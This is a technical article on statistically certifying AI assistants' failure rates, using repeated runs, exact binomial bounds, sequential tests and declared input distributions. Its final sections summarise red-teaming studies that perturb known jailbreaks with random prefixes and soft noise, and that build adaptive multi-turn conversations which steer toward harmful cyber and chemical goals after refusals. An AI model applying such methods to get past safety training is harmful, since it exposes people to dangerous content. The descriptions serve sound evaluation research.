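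It also gives evaluators information about the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard had similar average scores but varied in different ways. The tested models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Results on "Penguins in a Table" varied less between runs of the same question than results on "Formal Fallacies", but more from one question to another.

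This approach requires extra assumptions. The equation adds ability and difficulty, so it cannot represent an AI model that is unusually bad at one kind of question. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns that such additive equations may understate how much particular AI models and tasks interact. It recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods when data are sparse. It also found that the results on several benchmarks of AI agents were consistent with no true difference between the AI models, and that ordinary linear regressions, which ignore that results can only be pass or fail, attribute too much of the variance to noise and too little to the tasks and AI models.

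Assistant A would also violate the bell-curve assumption, because its questions fall into two groups, those it always passes and those it always fails. NIST notes that there are some ways to check the method's assumptions, and a benefits auditor who uses the method should report those checks. The auditor does not need the method to certify one assistant on a fixed list, because the average over the runs already estimates the right quantity.

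### How large the two parts are in practice

Real models fall somewhere between assistants A and C. Wang measured both kinds of variance, calling them data noise (between questions) and prediction noise (within questions), using results from more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the pass rates of individual questions followed a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution, where *p* is the model's average accuracy. In that distribution, exactly half of a model's variance is within questions and half is between them.

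If half the variance came from differences between questions and half from differences between runs of the same question, an assistant with a 5% failure rate would have about 0.024 of each. With 200 questions and 20 runs of each, its standard error would be about 0.24 points for the fixed list and 1.1 points for the wider population, a more than fourfold difference. The gap may be wider for a good assistant, because Wang found that more accurate models were more likely to pass or fail a given question on nearly every run.

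An evaluator can compare two models by giving both the same questions and subtracting the scores question by question, which statisticians call a paired comparison. Wang's main finding is that the prediction noise in the difference is usually larger than the data noise. Language models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the difficulty cancels out. If two versions of assistant A always failed the same 10 questions and always passed the rest, the difference would be zero on every question, even though all the variance in each version's own scores was between questions.

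On the 500 mathematics questions, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on 500 software tasks, it was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one run per question can detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Pairing the questions and averaging over many runs lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

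The finding has exceptions, such as a test of code reasoning where prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 but data noise was larger at 0.2. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so an audit of tone or harmful content might show a different pattern. The finding also does not imply that repeated runs will remove most of the error in one assistant's generalized rate, because pairing cancels the difficulty of the questions only when there are scores from a second model to subtract.

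### How far average and consistent performance diverge

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the all-pass rate directly. The test has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models and estimated the chance that four runs would all pass.

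For a prompt with *c* passes in *n* runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only passes:

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

In the benefits audit, a question that passed 19 of its 20 runs would have an estimated 75% chance of passing five in a row. Raising 19/20 to the fifth power gives 77%, but this method overestimates the chance on average.

The table gives results for four of the models. The third column, calculated from the first, is the four-run rate a model would have if it failed every prompt equally often, as assistant C does.

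| Model | One run passes | Four runs of a prompt all pass | The same, if failures were spread evenly | Four runs of all four related prompts pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 69.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 31.3% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra lost only 0.3 points when it had to pass each prompt four times instead of once. Nearly all its failures were on prompts it failed almost every time, so it resembles assistant A. GPT-6 Luna lost 14 points, which means it often passed a prompt on one attempt and failed it on another.

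Kelly and colleagues emphasize the last column, where a single failure in 16 runs fails the whole family. They describe the gap between this figure and near-perfect performance as a lack of reliability, but for the best models the gap is weak evidence of variation between runs. A model that always failed the same 2.2% of prompts, scattered at random, and always passed the rest would pass all four prompts in about 91.5% of families, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is no worse. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs and half from prompts with mixed results.

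A family's average failure rate can also hide large differences between its versions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which had 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three versions together had 11 failures in 324 runs. The family's average failure rate was about 21%, which is not close to the rate for any of the four versions.

The auditor should also decide how to mark refusals before the first run. A benefits assistant that declines to answer may leave the claimant no worse informed, but it has not given her the advice she needed. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs. If they had counted refusals and other missing answers as passes, its score in the last column would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

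In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured consistency separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model had that setting. Their measure, outcome consistency, is the average of $(2\hat p_i - 1)^2$ over the tasks, where $\hat p_i$ is the share of runs of task *i* that succeeded. It equals 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds exactly half the time.

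Multiplying out the square gives $1 - 4\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$, so outcome consistency is 1 minus four times the observed within-input variance. With unlimited runs, assistants A, B and C would score 1, 0.82 and 0.81. With few runs the score tends to be too high, and with a single run per task it is always 1. Scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of runs per task.

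Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online table of the results, reports that the first version of the measure mistakenly gave 0 to any task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded in three of five runs or in four. An auditor who quotes the study should use the corrected scores.

Accuracy and consistency can change separately. On a simulated airline service desk, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. The newer model succeeded far more often but was only slightly more consistent. With just 26 tasks, the small difference in consistency could easily be due to chance.

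An agent that fails reliably counts as consistent, so a high consistency score by itself is no evidence of quality. In the overall table, the least accurate agent succeeded 16.7% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, while another succeeded 71.1% of the time and scored 0.71. A benefits auditor would do better to certify the all-pass rate, since an assistant can score well on it only by being right every time.

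### Whether a fixed list is worth certifying

Wang argues that people rarely care about the fixed-set result alone. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, and neither ever changes an answer. The second is certainly better on those 100 questions, but each score could easily move by five on a different 100 questions of the same kind, so the result is no evidence that the second model knows more. Wang considers it appropriate to measure only the variation between runs when the goal is to memorize a specific set of questions, as in a driving test with published questions, or to solve particular open problems.

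That is right for most benchmarks, which are meant to measure a general ability. Many audits are closer to the driving test. The benefits agency might write the 200 questions itself, one for each rule the assistant has to get right, such as the deadline for an appeal or the savings limit for each payment. Those questions would be the requirement, and the agency would have no wider population of questions in mind.

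A fixed-set certificate also rests on weaker assumptions. The auditor creates the randomness by running the model, and can control how it is run. A certificate for a wider population needs questions drawn at random from that population, and few test lists meet that condition. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, and they caution that these are not a uniform sample of everyday queries. A generalized error bar around their scores would account for chance in which prompts were drawn, but not for the deliberate choice of hard ones.

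One danger in certifying a fixed list is that a provider who knows the questions can train the model on them and pass without improving anywhere else. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and kept 432 private for a similar reason. The agency could similarly publish the rules and keep the wording of the questions secret.

A good average can also hide a question the model always fails. This is worse when every question is a requirement, and in that case the auditor should set a limit for each question as well as for the average.

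For the benefits audit, the choice depends on where the 200 questions came from. If the agency wrote them as requirements, the auditor should certify the fixed-set failure rate and report the result for each question. If the auditor drew them at random from real enquiries, the agency probably wants the generalized rate. With 120 failures in 4,000 runs, the upper bound on the generalized rate stays close to the fixed set's upper bound of 3.5% if the failures are spread evenly across the questions, but rises to nearly 6% if they all come from six questions.

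## How many repeated runs a certified bound needs

The number of runs depends mostly on whether the certificate covers the average over the list or each question on it. If the benefits assistant passes all 4,000 runs, the auditor can certify with 95% confidence that its fixed-set failure rate is at most 0.075%. But the bound for any single question is 13.9%, and getting it below 1% takes 299 runs of that question without a failure.

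### The procedure

The auditor should complete the first three steps before seeing any output.

1. Fix the configuration and record everything known about it.
2. Declare the quantity, the threshold and the confidence level. Suppose the agency wants the fixed-set failure rate to be at most 4%, with 95% confidence.
3. Set the number of runs. Every question should get the same number, so that each counts equally in the average.
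4. Draw the outputs, each in a fresh conversation. It is better to go through the whole list once per session, over many sessions, than to send one question 20 times in a row.
5. Count the failures, including empty answers and timeouts.
6. Calculate the upper bound and compare it with the threshold.
7. Report the bound together with the counts, dates, configuration and assumptions.

With 120 failures, the benefits certificate could read: "With 95% confidence, the assistant's average failure rate on these 200 questions was at most 3.5%, based on 120 failures in 4,000 independent outputs." It would then list the configuration and the dates.

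### From a count to a bound

The reasoning that gave a bound of 45% for five matching runs works for any number of runs. If each of *n* independent outputs fails with probability *p*, all of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the zero-failure bound:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, so ten times as many clean runs give a bound about ten times lower.

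If *x* of the outputs fail, the auditor looks for the failure rate at which *x* or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. That rate is the solution *U* of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}U^k(1-U)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

Statisticians call this the exact binomial or Clopper-Pearson bound. In a spreadsheet, the formula BETA.INV(0.95, *x*+1, *n*−*x*) returns it.

| Failures | Bound from 20 runs of one question | Bound from 4,000 outputs over the list |
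|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9% | 0.075% |
| 1 | 21.6% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 28.3% | 0.16% |
| 120 | – | 3.48% |

Simpler formulas give higher bounds. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) adds $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$ to the observed rate, which would put the bound for 120 failures at 4.9%, too high for the agency's threshold. Maurer and Pontil's formula, from *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009), also uses the variance of the results and gives about 3.9%. Both work for partial scores such as 0.7, where the binomial formula does not apply, but there is no reason to use them for pass-or-fail marks.

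The agency can also use the exact bound to plan how many runs to do. A good assistant can miss the threshold by bad luck, and more runs make that less likely. The table applies to an assistant that has a 3% chance of failing each question, which the agency would want to accept.

| Runs per question | Outputs | Most failures that still give a bound under 4% | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3 | 15% |
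| 5 | 1,000 | 29 | 47% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 65 | 77% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 139 | 96% |

The certificate is equally trustworthy in every row, because an assistant whose true failure rate is above 4% has at most a 5% chance of being certified. The extra runs reduce the chance of refusing an assistant whose true rate is below 4%. An assistant that fails 3.9% of the time would need far more than 20 runs per question to have a good chance of passing.

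### A limit for every question

The agency may also want a limit on each question separately. For one question and a limit of 1%, the auditor needs 299 runs, the smallest *n* for which $0.99^n$ is at most 0.05.

The number of runs needed for the whole list depends on how the auditor will use the results. Suppose the auditor will issue one certificate, stating that every question fails less than 1% of the time, only if all 200 questions pass every run. Then 299 runs of each question are enough, or 59,800 outputs in total. If any question fails 1% of the time or more, it has less than a 5% chance of passing all 299 runs, and the other 199 questions can only make a wrong certificate less likely.

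The auditor might instead certify separately each question that had no failures, but this takes more runs. If the model failed each of the 200 questions 1% of the time, about ten questions would pass all 299 runs by luck, and the auditor would wrongly certify them. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% risk of error equally among the 200 questions, so that each gets 0.025%. Each question then needs 826 runs without a failure, or 165,200 outputs in total, and the auditor can be 95% confident that no certification is wrong. If runs of different questions are independent, a slightly more exact correction reduces the 826 to 823.

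Zero failures is a harsh standard over so many runs. A question that fails once in 1,000 runs is ten times better than the limit, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs and a 56% chance in 826. The auditor can allow a few failures in exchange for more runs:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to certify one question below 1% | Chance that a question with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
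|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

Even with three failures allowed, 200 such questions would all pass only about one time in five. An agency that wants a limit on every question should therefore expect either to repair or remove some questions and test again, or to choose a looser limit than 1%.

### Pooling questions that fail at different rates

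The binomial formula assumes that every output has the same chance of failing. The 4,000 outputs come from 200 questions, some easy and some hard, so the assumption is false. The bound is still valid for the average chance of failing.

With zero failures, the proof takes one line. If question *i* fails with probability $p_i$ and each question has *R* runs, the chance of a completely clean result is the product of all the $(1-p_i)^R$. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means says that a product of *N* non-negative numbers is never larger than their average raised to the power *N*. So

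$$\prod_i (1-p_i)^R \le (1-\bar p)^{NR}$$

If questions fail at different rates, the chance of seeing no failures is no higher than if they all failed at the average rate. For example, if one question never fails and another fails 10% of the time, one run of each has a 90% chance of producing no failures. If both failed 5% of the time, the chance would be 90.25%. The formula for equal failure rates is therefore conservative, because it never understates the chance of seeing no failures.

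When some outputs fail, the auditor needs a deeper result from *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Hoeffding, 1956), which proves that, for a given average probability, the count varies most when all the probabilities are equal. In particular, the count is then most likely to fall at least one below its expected value. A misleadingly low failure count would make an upper bound wrong, so the binomial calculation, which assumes equal probabilities, again covers the worst case.

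That argument does not cover the case where the count is less than one below its expected value, and several later authors overlooked this. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, trace the mistake to an unclear remark in Hoeffding's paper and work out where the usual bounds hold. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on an average failure rate is valid unless exactly one output passes. This exception does not matter for certification, because no auditor would certify a model after 3,999 failures in 4,000 outputs.

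The reverse of that exception could matter to a critic who wants to prove that an assistant fails at least some of the time. After exactly one failure, the usual lower bound on the failure rate is slightly too high, and its true confidence can drop from 95% to about 94.9%. The correct lower bound is 0.05/*n*. Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, give the same bounds in a form that standard software can calculate, and prove that they are the best possible among bounds that rise with the number of failures.

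Auditors should be careful with intervals shorter than Clopper-Pearson's. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) lists several exact refinements of Clopper-Pearson that keep the promised confidence when all outputs have the same failure probability, but they may not keep it when that probability differs between questions. Mattner and Tasto show that one of them, the two-sided Sterne interval, fails with just two trials that have unequal failure probabilities. They also prove that the ordinary two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval remains valid for unequal trials at any confidence level of 50% or more.

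Safe pooling makes the bound wider than necessary for some assistants. The imaginary assistant A, which always fails the same 10 questions, would fail 200 of 4,000 runs every time. Its fixed-set rate is 5%, but the binomial bound is 5.6%. The auditor cannot claim 5%, because 20 identical results on a question do not prove that the next one will be the same.

### Certifying the variance itself

An agency may ask for a limit on how much the assistant's results vary, as well as how often they are wrong. For pass-or-fail marks, the variance between runs of one question is $p(1-p)$. This rises with $p$ to a maximum of 0.25 at one half, so an upper bound on $p$ below one half also gives an upper bound on the variance. That bound is 0.139 × 0.861, or 0.12, after 20 clean runs of the question, and 0.0099 after 299.

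The same calculation works for the average within-input variance over the list, which cannot exceed $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. With 120 failures in 4,000 outputs, the limit is 0.034. But this limit includes variation between inputs, so it can be much too high.

The auditor can get a better bound by pairing the runs. The probability that one of two independent runs of a question passes and the other fails is $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the question's variance. The auditor pairs run 1 with run 2, run 3 with run 4 and so on, which gives ten pairs per question and 2,000 in all, then counts the pairs that disagree. Half of the exact upper bound on the share of such pairs is an upper bound on the average within-input variance. If 40 of the 2,000 pairs disagree, the upper bound is 2.6% for the share and 0.013 for the variance. The auditor must choose the pairing before seeing the results.

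This also shows why the auditor needs at least two runs per question. Wang points out that with a single run per question, the auditor can measure only the total noise.

For scores anywhere between 0 and 1, Maurer and Pontil proved a bound on the standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance. If *s* is the standard deviation of *n* observed scores, then with 95% confidence

$$\sigma \le s + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 20}{n-1}}$$

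At 20 runs, the added term is 0.56. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the bound is uninformative even if all 20 scores are identical. The term falls to 0.25 at 100 runs and 0.08 at 1,000, and reaching 0.05 takes 2,398 runs.

Maurer and Pontil's proof also covers scores pooled from different questions. With 4,000 outputs the added term is 0.04, but *s* then includes the differences between questions and so overstates the variation between runs. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2025) give a tighter method in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*. As the number of runs grows, their interval for the variance becomes at most half as wide as Maurer and Pontil's. Their method requires every score to have the same mean and variance, so it suits many runs of one question but not pooled scores.

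### Runs that are not independent

All these numbers assume that one output has no effect on another. Caching can break this assumption. If a service stores its answer to a question and returns it whenever the question comes up again, 20 runs contain only one draw from the model. If all 20 outputs were clean, the auditor would report that the failure rate is at most 13.9%, but a single clean draw supports only a bound of 95%. If this happened on all 200 questions, the 4,000 clean outputs would support a bound of 1.5% instead of 0.075%.

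The usual sign of reused answers is word-for-word repetition, especially of long answers that arrive unusually fast. The auditor should compare the full texts and response times, since repetition would not be visible in the pass-or-fail marks. Providers also offer prompt caching, which does not affect independence because it saves only the processed input, and the model still generates a new answer each time.

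Outputs can also share a condition that changes over time, such as server load or software version. Failures then cluster in certain sessions. Suppose the first ten passes through the list produce 45 failures and the last ten produce 75. If nothing had changed, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

The certificate can still be correct after such a change. If the outputs are independent within each session's conditions, the auditor has again pooled outputs with unequal failure probabilities, and the bound holds for the average over the sessions tested, but not for other days. If the certificate is meant to cover other days, runs from the same day carry less information than independent runs. Suppose the auditor collects 400 outputs on each of ten days, and the assistant's daily failure rate typically moves 1.7 points away from its average. The correlation between two outputs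 from the same day is then about 0.01, and the 4,000 outputs carry roughly as much information as 800 independent ones. The bound would rise from 3.5% to about 4.2%, above the agency's threshold. The auditor therefore has good reason to add days rather than runs per day.

Repeated runs can count as independent when each answer is a fresh draw from the model. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, argues that they never can, because each token depends on the tokens before it and all runs share the same prompt and model. But the dependence between tokens stays within one answer and does not carry over to the next. The shared prompt and model do not make the runs dependent either, because they are part of what a fixed-set certificate describes. Żatuchin is right to worry about caching and drift, but an auditor can test for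 both.

Those tests can fail too. Żatuchin applied three of them to another group's data, in which ChatGPT answered each question 100 times. The control was 180 combinations of politically neutral questions and personas. A regression test flagged a change over time in 142 of them, while a test that compares whole distributions flagged none. Żatuchin attributes the first result to a defect in the regression test and recommends a permutation test instead. In that test, the auditor repeatedly reassigns each question's results at random to the first or second half of the audit, and checks how often the difference between the halves is at least as large as the real one.

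### Errors by the grader

If a grader makes the same mistake every time, more runs only give a narrower bound on the wrong quantity. This can happen with ordinary code as well as with a language model. In one of Żatuchin's datasets, a program that searched for the accounting firm EY also matched those letters inside longer words, so it counted the firm in 2,912 of 3,750 answers. The corrected count was 437. In another dataset, the program counted how often the word "research" appeared, and the first version of the paper used this as the number of brands.

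A person who reads even a small random sample of the outputs would notice errors of that size. Smaller errors need a calculation. In the benefits audit, people can re-mark all 120 failures, which removes any false alarms. Wrong answers among the 3,880 passes are a greater danger because they make the assistant look better than it is.

Suppose people re-mark 300 randomly chosen passes and agree with all of them. Some of the remaining passes could still be wrong. The auditor splits the 5% risk of error equally between the grader and the assistant. By the zero-failure formula at 97.5% confidence, up to 1.2% of the passes, or 47 outputs, could be wrong. Adding these to the 120 gives 167 possible failures, for which the exact bound at 97.5% confidence is 4.8%, compared with 3.5% if the grader's errors are ignored. To bring the bound below the 4% threshold, the auditor would have to re-mark many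 more passes.

*Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts an automatically detected mismatch as a model error only after an audit confirms it. It also counts repeated failures on the same prompt as one discovery. A benefits auditor should report both the total number of failures and the number of different questions on which they occurred.

### Stopping when the result looks good

An auditor who checks the results along the way and stops when they look good is much more likely to issue a wrong certificate. Suppose a model fails a question 1% of the time. It has about a 5% chance of passing 299 runs in a row. If the auditor starts again after every failed attempt and reports only the successful one, allowing ten attempts raises the chance of a wrong certificate to about 40%. Signs of this are a number of runs that the auditor didn't declare in advance, or logs that contain more outputs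 than the report.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs and calculate the bound once. An auditor who wants to check the results earlier can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at a single sample size chosen beforehand. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed versions that hold for any number of looks and still narrow towards zero width. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that the analyst can recalculate continuously and use the data to decide when to stop.

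A related test updates a score after every run. To show that the model fails a question less than 1% of the time, the auditor starts with a score of 1 and bets that the true failure rate is 0.1%. Each pass multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in 20 by Ville's inequality. The auditor may therefore check the score after every run and certify the question as soon as it reaches 20.

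A sequential plan takes 332 clean runs, compared with 299 under the fixed plan. Each failure raises the requirement by about 254 clean runs but does not end the audit. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same principle to detect providers that misreport usage. Its audit sends random prompts one after another and raises an alarm when the accumulated evidence passes 20, which keeps the rate of false alarms at no more than 5%.

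No stopping rule can do much better than 299 runs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the average number of trials that any valid certificate needs. The bound was developed for claims about the inner workings of neural networks, but it also covers this simpler case. For a question that never fails and a failure-rate limit of 1%, the minimum is $\ln 20/(-\ln 0.99)$, or 298.1 runs. The paper's all-purpose rule, which does not require a guess about the true failure rate, would need 984 clean runs if it weighted all failure rates equally and the auditor looked after each run.

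For the average over a list, checking the score early can save runs. Suppose the auditor bets on a failure rate of 3% against the agency's 4% limit. Each success multiplies the score by 0.97/0.96, and each failure multiplies it by 0.75. If every question fails 3% of the time, the score reaches 20 after about 12 rounds of the list on average, compared with the fixed plan's 20 rounds, though some audits would take more than 20. The auditor should check the score only after complete rounds, because several easy questions in a row could push it up partway through the list. Over a complete round, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means again ensures that differences in failure rates between questions do not inflate the score.

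### Żatuchin's protocol for repeated queries

*The Dice Roll Method* sets out nine steps for a repeated-query audit. Several are also part of the certification procedure, including logging the model, endpoint and date of every call, registering the analysis in advance, testing for drift and keeping the raw outputs. The audit differs from certification mainly in how it sets the number of runs.

Żatuchin recommends a pilot of ten runs per question, followed by a calculation:

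$$n = 4 \times \frac{\text{variance between runs of the same question}}{\text{variance between questions}}$$

This gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in the questions' average scores comes from real differences between the questions. The coefficient measures how well an audit can tell one question from another, which is useful for ranking, but it does not bound a failure rate.

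For the imaginary assistant B, which fails only half the questions, the formula requires 72 runs per question. For assistant C, which fails every question equally often, no number of runs is enough. Yet 20 runs per question are enough to measure both assistants' failure rates on the fixed set to within about a third of a percentage point. For assistant A, whose results never vary, the formula requires only one run, but one run can't show that the results never vary.

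In Żatuchin's data, the number of runs needed also depended on the questions. For 250 different questions about brands, put to three models, one run was enough to reach 0.8. For five versions of one question about gifts, the formula gave 56 runs, but the data were so sparse that the plausible range ran from 19 to infinity. The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs: 5 to 7 for exploration, 10 to 12 to confirm a finding and 15 to 20 for rigorous work. Żatuchin withdrew these recommendations after discovering that the figures behind them came from synthetic data, so auditors should not use them if they find them quoted elsewhere.

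The formula itself performed better. Żatuchin tested it on three datasets from other research groups. Of its 39 predictions about the reliability of longer series of runs, 37 were accurate and two were partly accurate. None of the datasets concerned brands. Żatuchin also runs a company that sells a product based on the protocol.

The paper also estimates costs at an average of half a cent per call, or $1 for each pass through the 200 benefits questions. The 20 passes behind a bound on the average would cost $20. A single certificate that every question fails less than 1% of the time would cost $299, and separate verdicts on all 200 questions would cost $826. Long prompts, models that write out their reasoning, and people to check the grader would all add to the cost.

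## Certifying over a population of inputs in place of a fixed list

To certify the generalized failure rate, an auditor can declare a probability distribution over benefits questions, draw 4,000 new questions from it and run each one once. This takes the same number of model calls as running a fixed list of 200 questions 20 times each, but the bound now covers the whole population the questions were drawn from.

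### What is random in each design

Declaring a distribution means publishing a procedure that anyone could use to draw more inputs. The procedure could be a random draw from last year's enquiries, or a program that picks a benefit, a type of household, a number of working hours and a wording, each with a stated probability.

| | Fixed list | Declared distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | The auditor fixes the questions | The auditor fixes the procedure for drawing questions |
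| To get each output | Run a listed question again | Draw a new question and run it once |
| What varies by chance | The model's output | The question and the model's output |
| What the bound covers | Fixed-set failure rate | Generalized failure rate |

One run per question is enough because the auditor no longer needs to know how often any particular question fails. Before the auditor draws the questions, every output has the same chance of failing, equal to the average failure rate over the distribution. The 4,000 outputs are also independent, so the exact binomial bound applies. If 120 of them fail, the generalized failure rate is at most 3.5% with 95% confidence.

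For a given total number of outputs, the standard error of the generalized rate is smallest with one run per question. Suppose an assistant fails 5% of the time, with half the variance between questions and half between runs of the same question. Asking 4,000 questions once each then gives a standard error of 0.34 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for asking 200 questions 20 times each.

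In practice, the design requires someone to know the right answers to 4,000 different questions. The auditor would also have to rerun each failed question to find out whether the model gets it wrong every time or only occasionally.

### LLMCert-B and bias between groups

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, apply this design to bias. Their method, LLMCert-B, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Each draw is a set of prompts that differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as "woman" in one prompt and "man" in the other. The model answers each prompt separately, and a program called a bias detector compares the answers. The method bounds the probability

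$$\Pr_{P \sim \Delta}\big[D(L(P_1), \dots, L(P_s)) = 0\big]$$

where *P* is a set of *s* prompts drawn from the declared distribution Δ, *L* is the model and *D* is the detector, which returns 0 if it finds no bias.

To create a distribution, Chaudhary and colleagues start with one set of prompts and put the same random prefix in front of each prompt in it. They use three kinds of prefix:

- Random prefixes are meaningless strings of tokens, each drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.
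- Mixtures start from a well-known jailbreak, a text written to get round a model's safety training. A program inserts instructions from other jailbreaks at random and then replaces a few tokens.
- Soft prefixes add random noise to the numbers that represent the jailbreak inside the model. They require access to the model's internals, so they work only on open models.

The researchers tested for gender bias with 250 unfinished sentences about professions and for racial bias with 48 stereotypes. For each sentence and kind of prefix, they drew 50 prefixes and calculated an exact two-sided 95% interval. The table gives the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unbiased result for the profession sentences. Newer models have replaced all those in the table, so these results are historical.

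| Model | Unbiased with the original jailbreak | Random prefixes | Mixtures | Soft prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% | 30–52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% | – |
| Vicuna 7B | 89.4% | 93–100% | 90–99% | 73–89% |
| GPT-4 | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% | – |

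The other three models, Vicuna 13B and two sizes of Llama 2, had average lower bounds of at least 91% throughout.

A fixed test can miss bias that appears when the prompt varies. GPT-4 gave almost no biased answers after the original jailbreak, but variations on that jailbreak lowered its average bounds to 80–96%. Even the highest scores don't rule out bias. If all 50 draws are unbiased, the lower bound is $0.025^{1/50}$, or 92.9%. No model could have scored higher, and one with this score might still give biased answers 7% of the time.

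The ranges are wide because each certificate covers one sentence and uses only 50 draws. An auditor who needed only the average over the 250 sentences could pool all 12,500 draws and estimate it to within about one point.

The detector agreed with human judgments of bias in only 76% of cases on the profession sentences, and more draws would not correct its errors. It also counts a refusal to answer as unbiased. If outputs vary between runs, the detector can mistake chance for bias. Suppose a model agrees with a stereotype in 10% of runs, whichever group the prompt names. Its answers about two groups would disagree 18% of the time, although it treats both groups alike. An auditor could check for this by sending the same prompt twice and counting how often the two answers disagree.

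### Whole conversations

Each input drawn from the population can also be an entire conversation. In *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) bound the probability that a model reveals dangerous information at any point in a conversation. They took 68 harmful goals, 28 involving chemical or biological harm and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal, they had language models write related but less harmful questions and kept 100 of them. They then linked questions that were similar in meaning but not near-duplicates.

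A computer builds each conversation by moving at random from question to question, never using one twice. Wang and colleagues declared four rules for choosing the questions:

- Unlinked: it picks any unused question, sometimes with a jailbreak in front.
- Linked: each question has a link to the one before.
- Linked to the goal: the questions are linked, and the last one is close to the harmful goal.
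- Adaptive: it tends to move closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal.

For each goal and rule they drew 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers and calculated an exact 95% interval. Each conversation counts as one draw, so it does not matter that later answers depend on earlier ones. These are the median bounds on the probability of a harmful answer for the cybercrime goals, again for models that have since been superseded:

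| Model | Unlinked | Linked | Linked to the goal | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |

On the chemical and biological goals, the median interval for Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.1–11% under every rule, which corresponds to finding one harmful conversation in 50.

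Under the adaptive rule, a model's own refusals determine which questions come next, so two models can face quite different conversations. The certificate bounds the success of one attack strategy. It is reasonable to compare models on that bound, but it does not apply to a common set of inputs.

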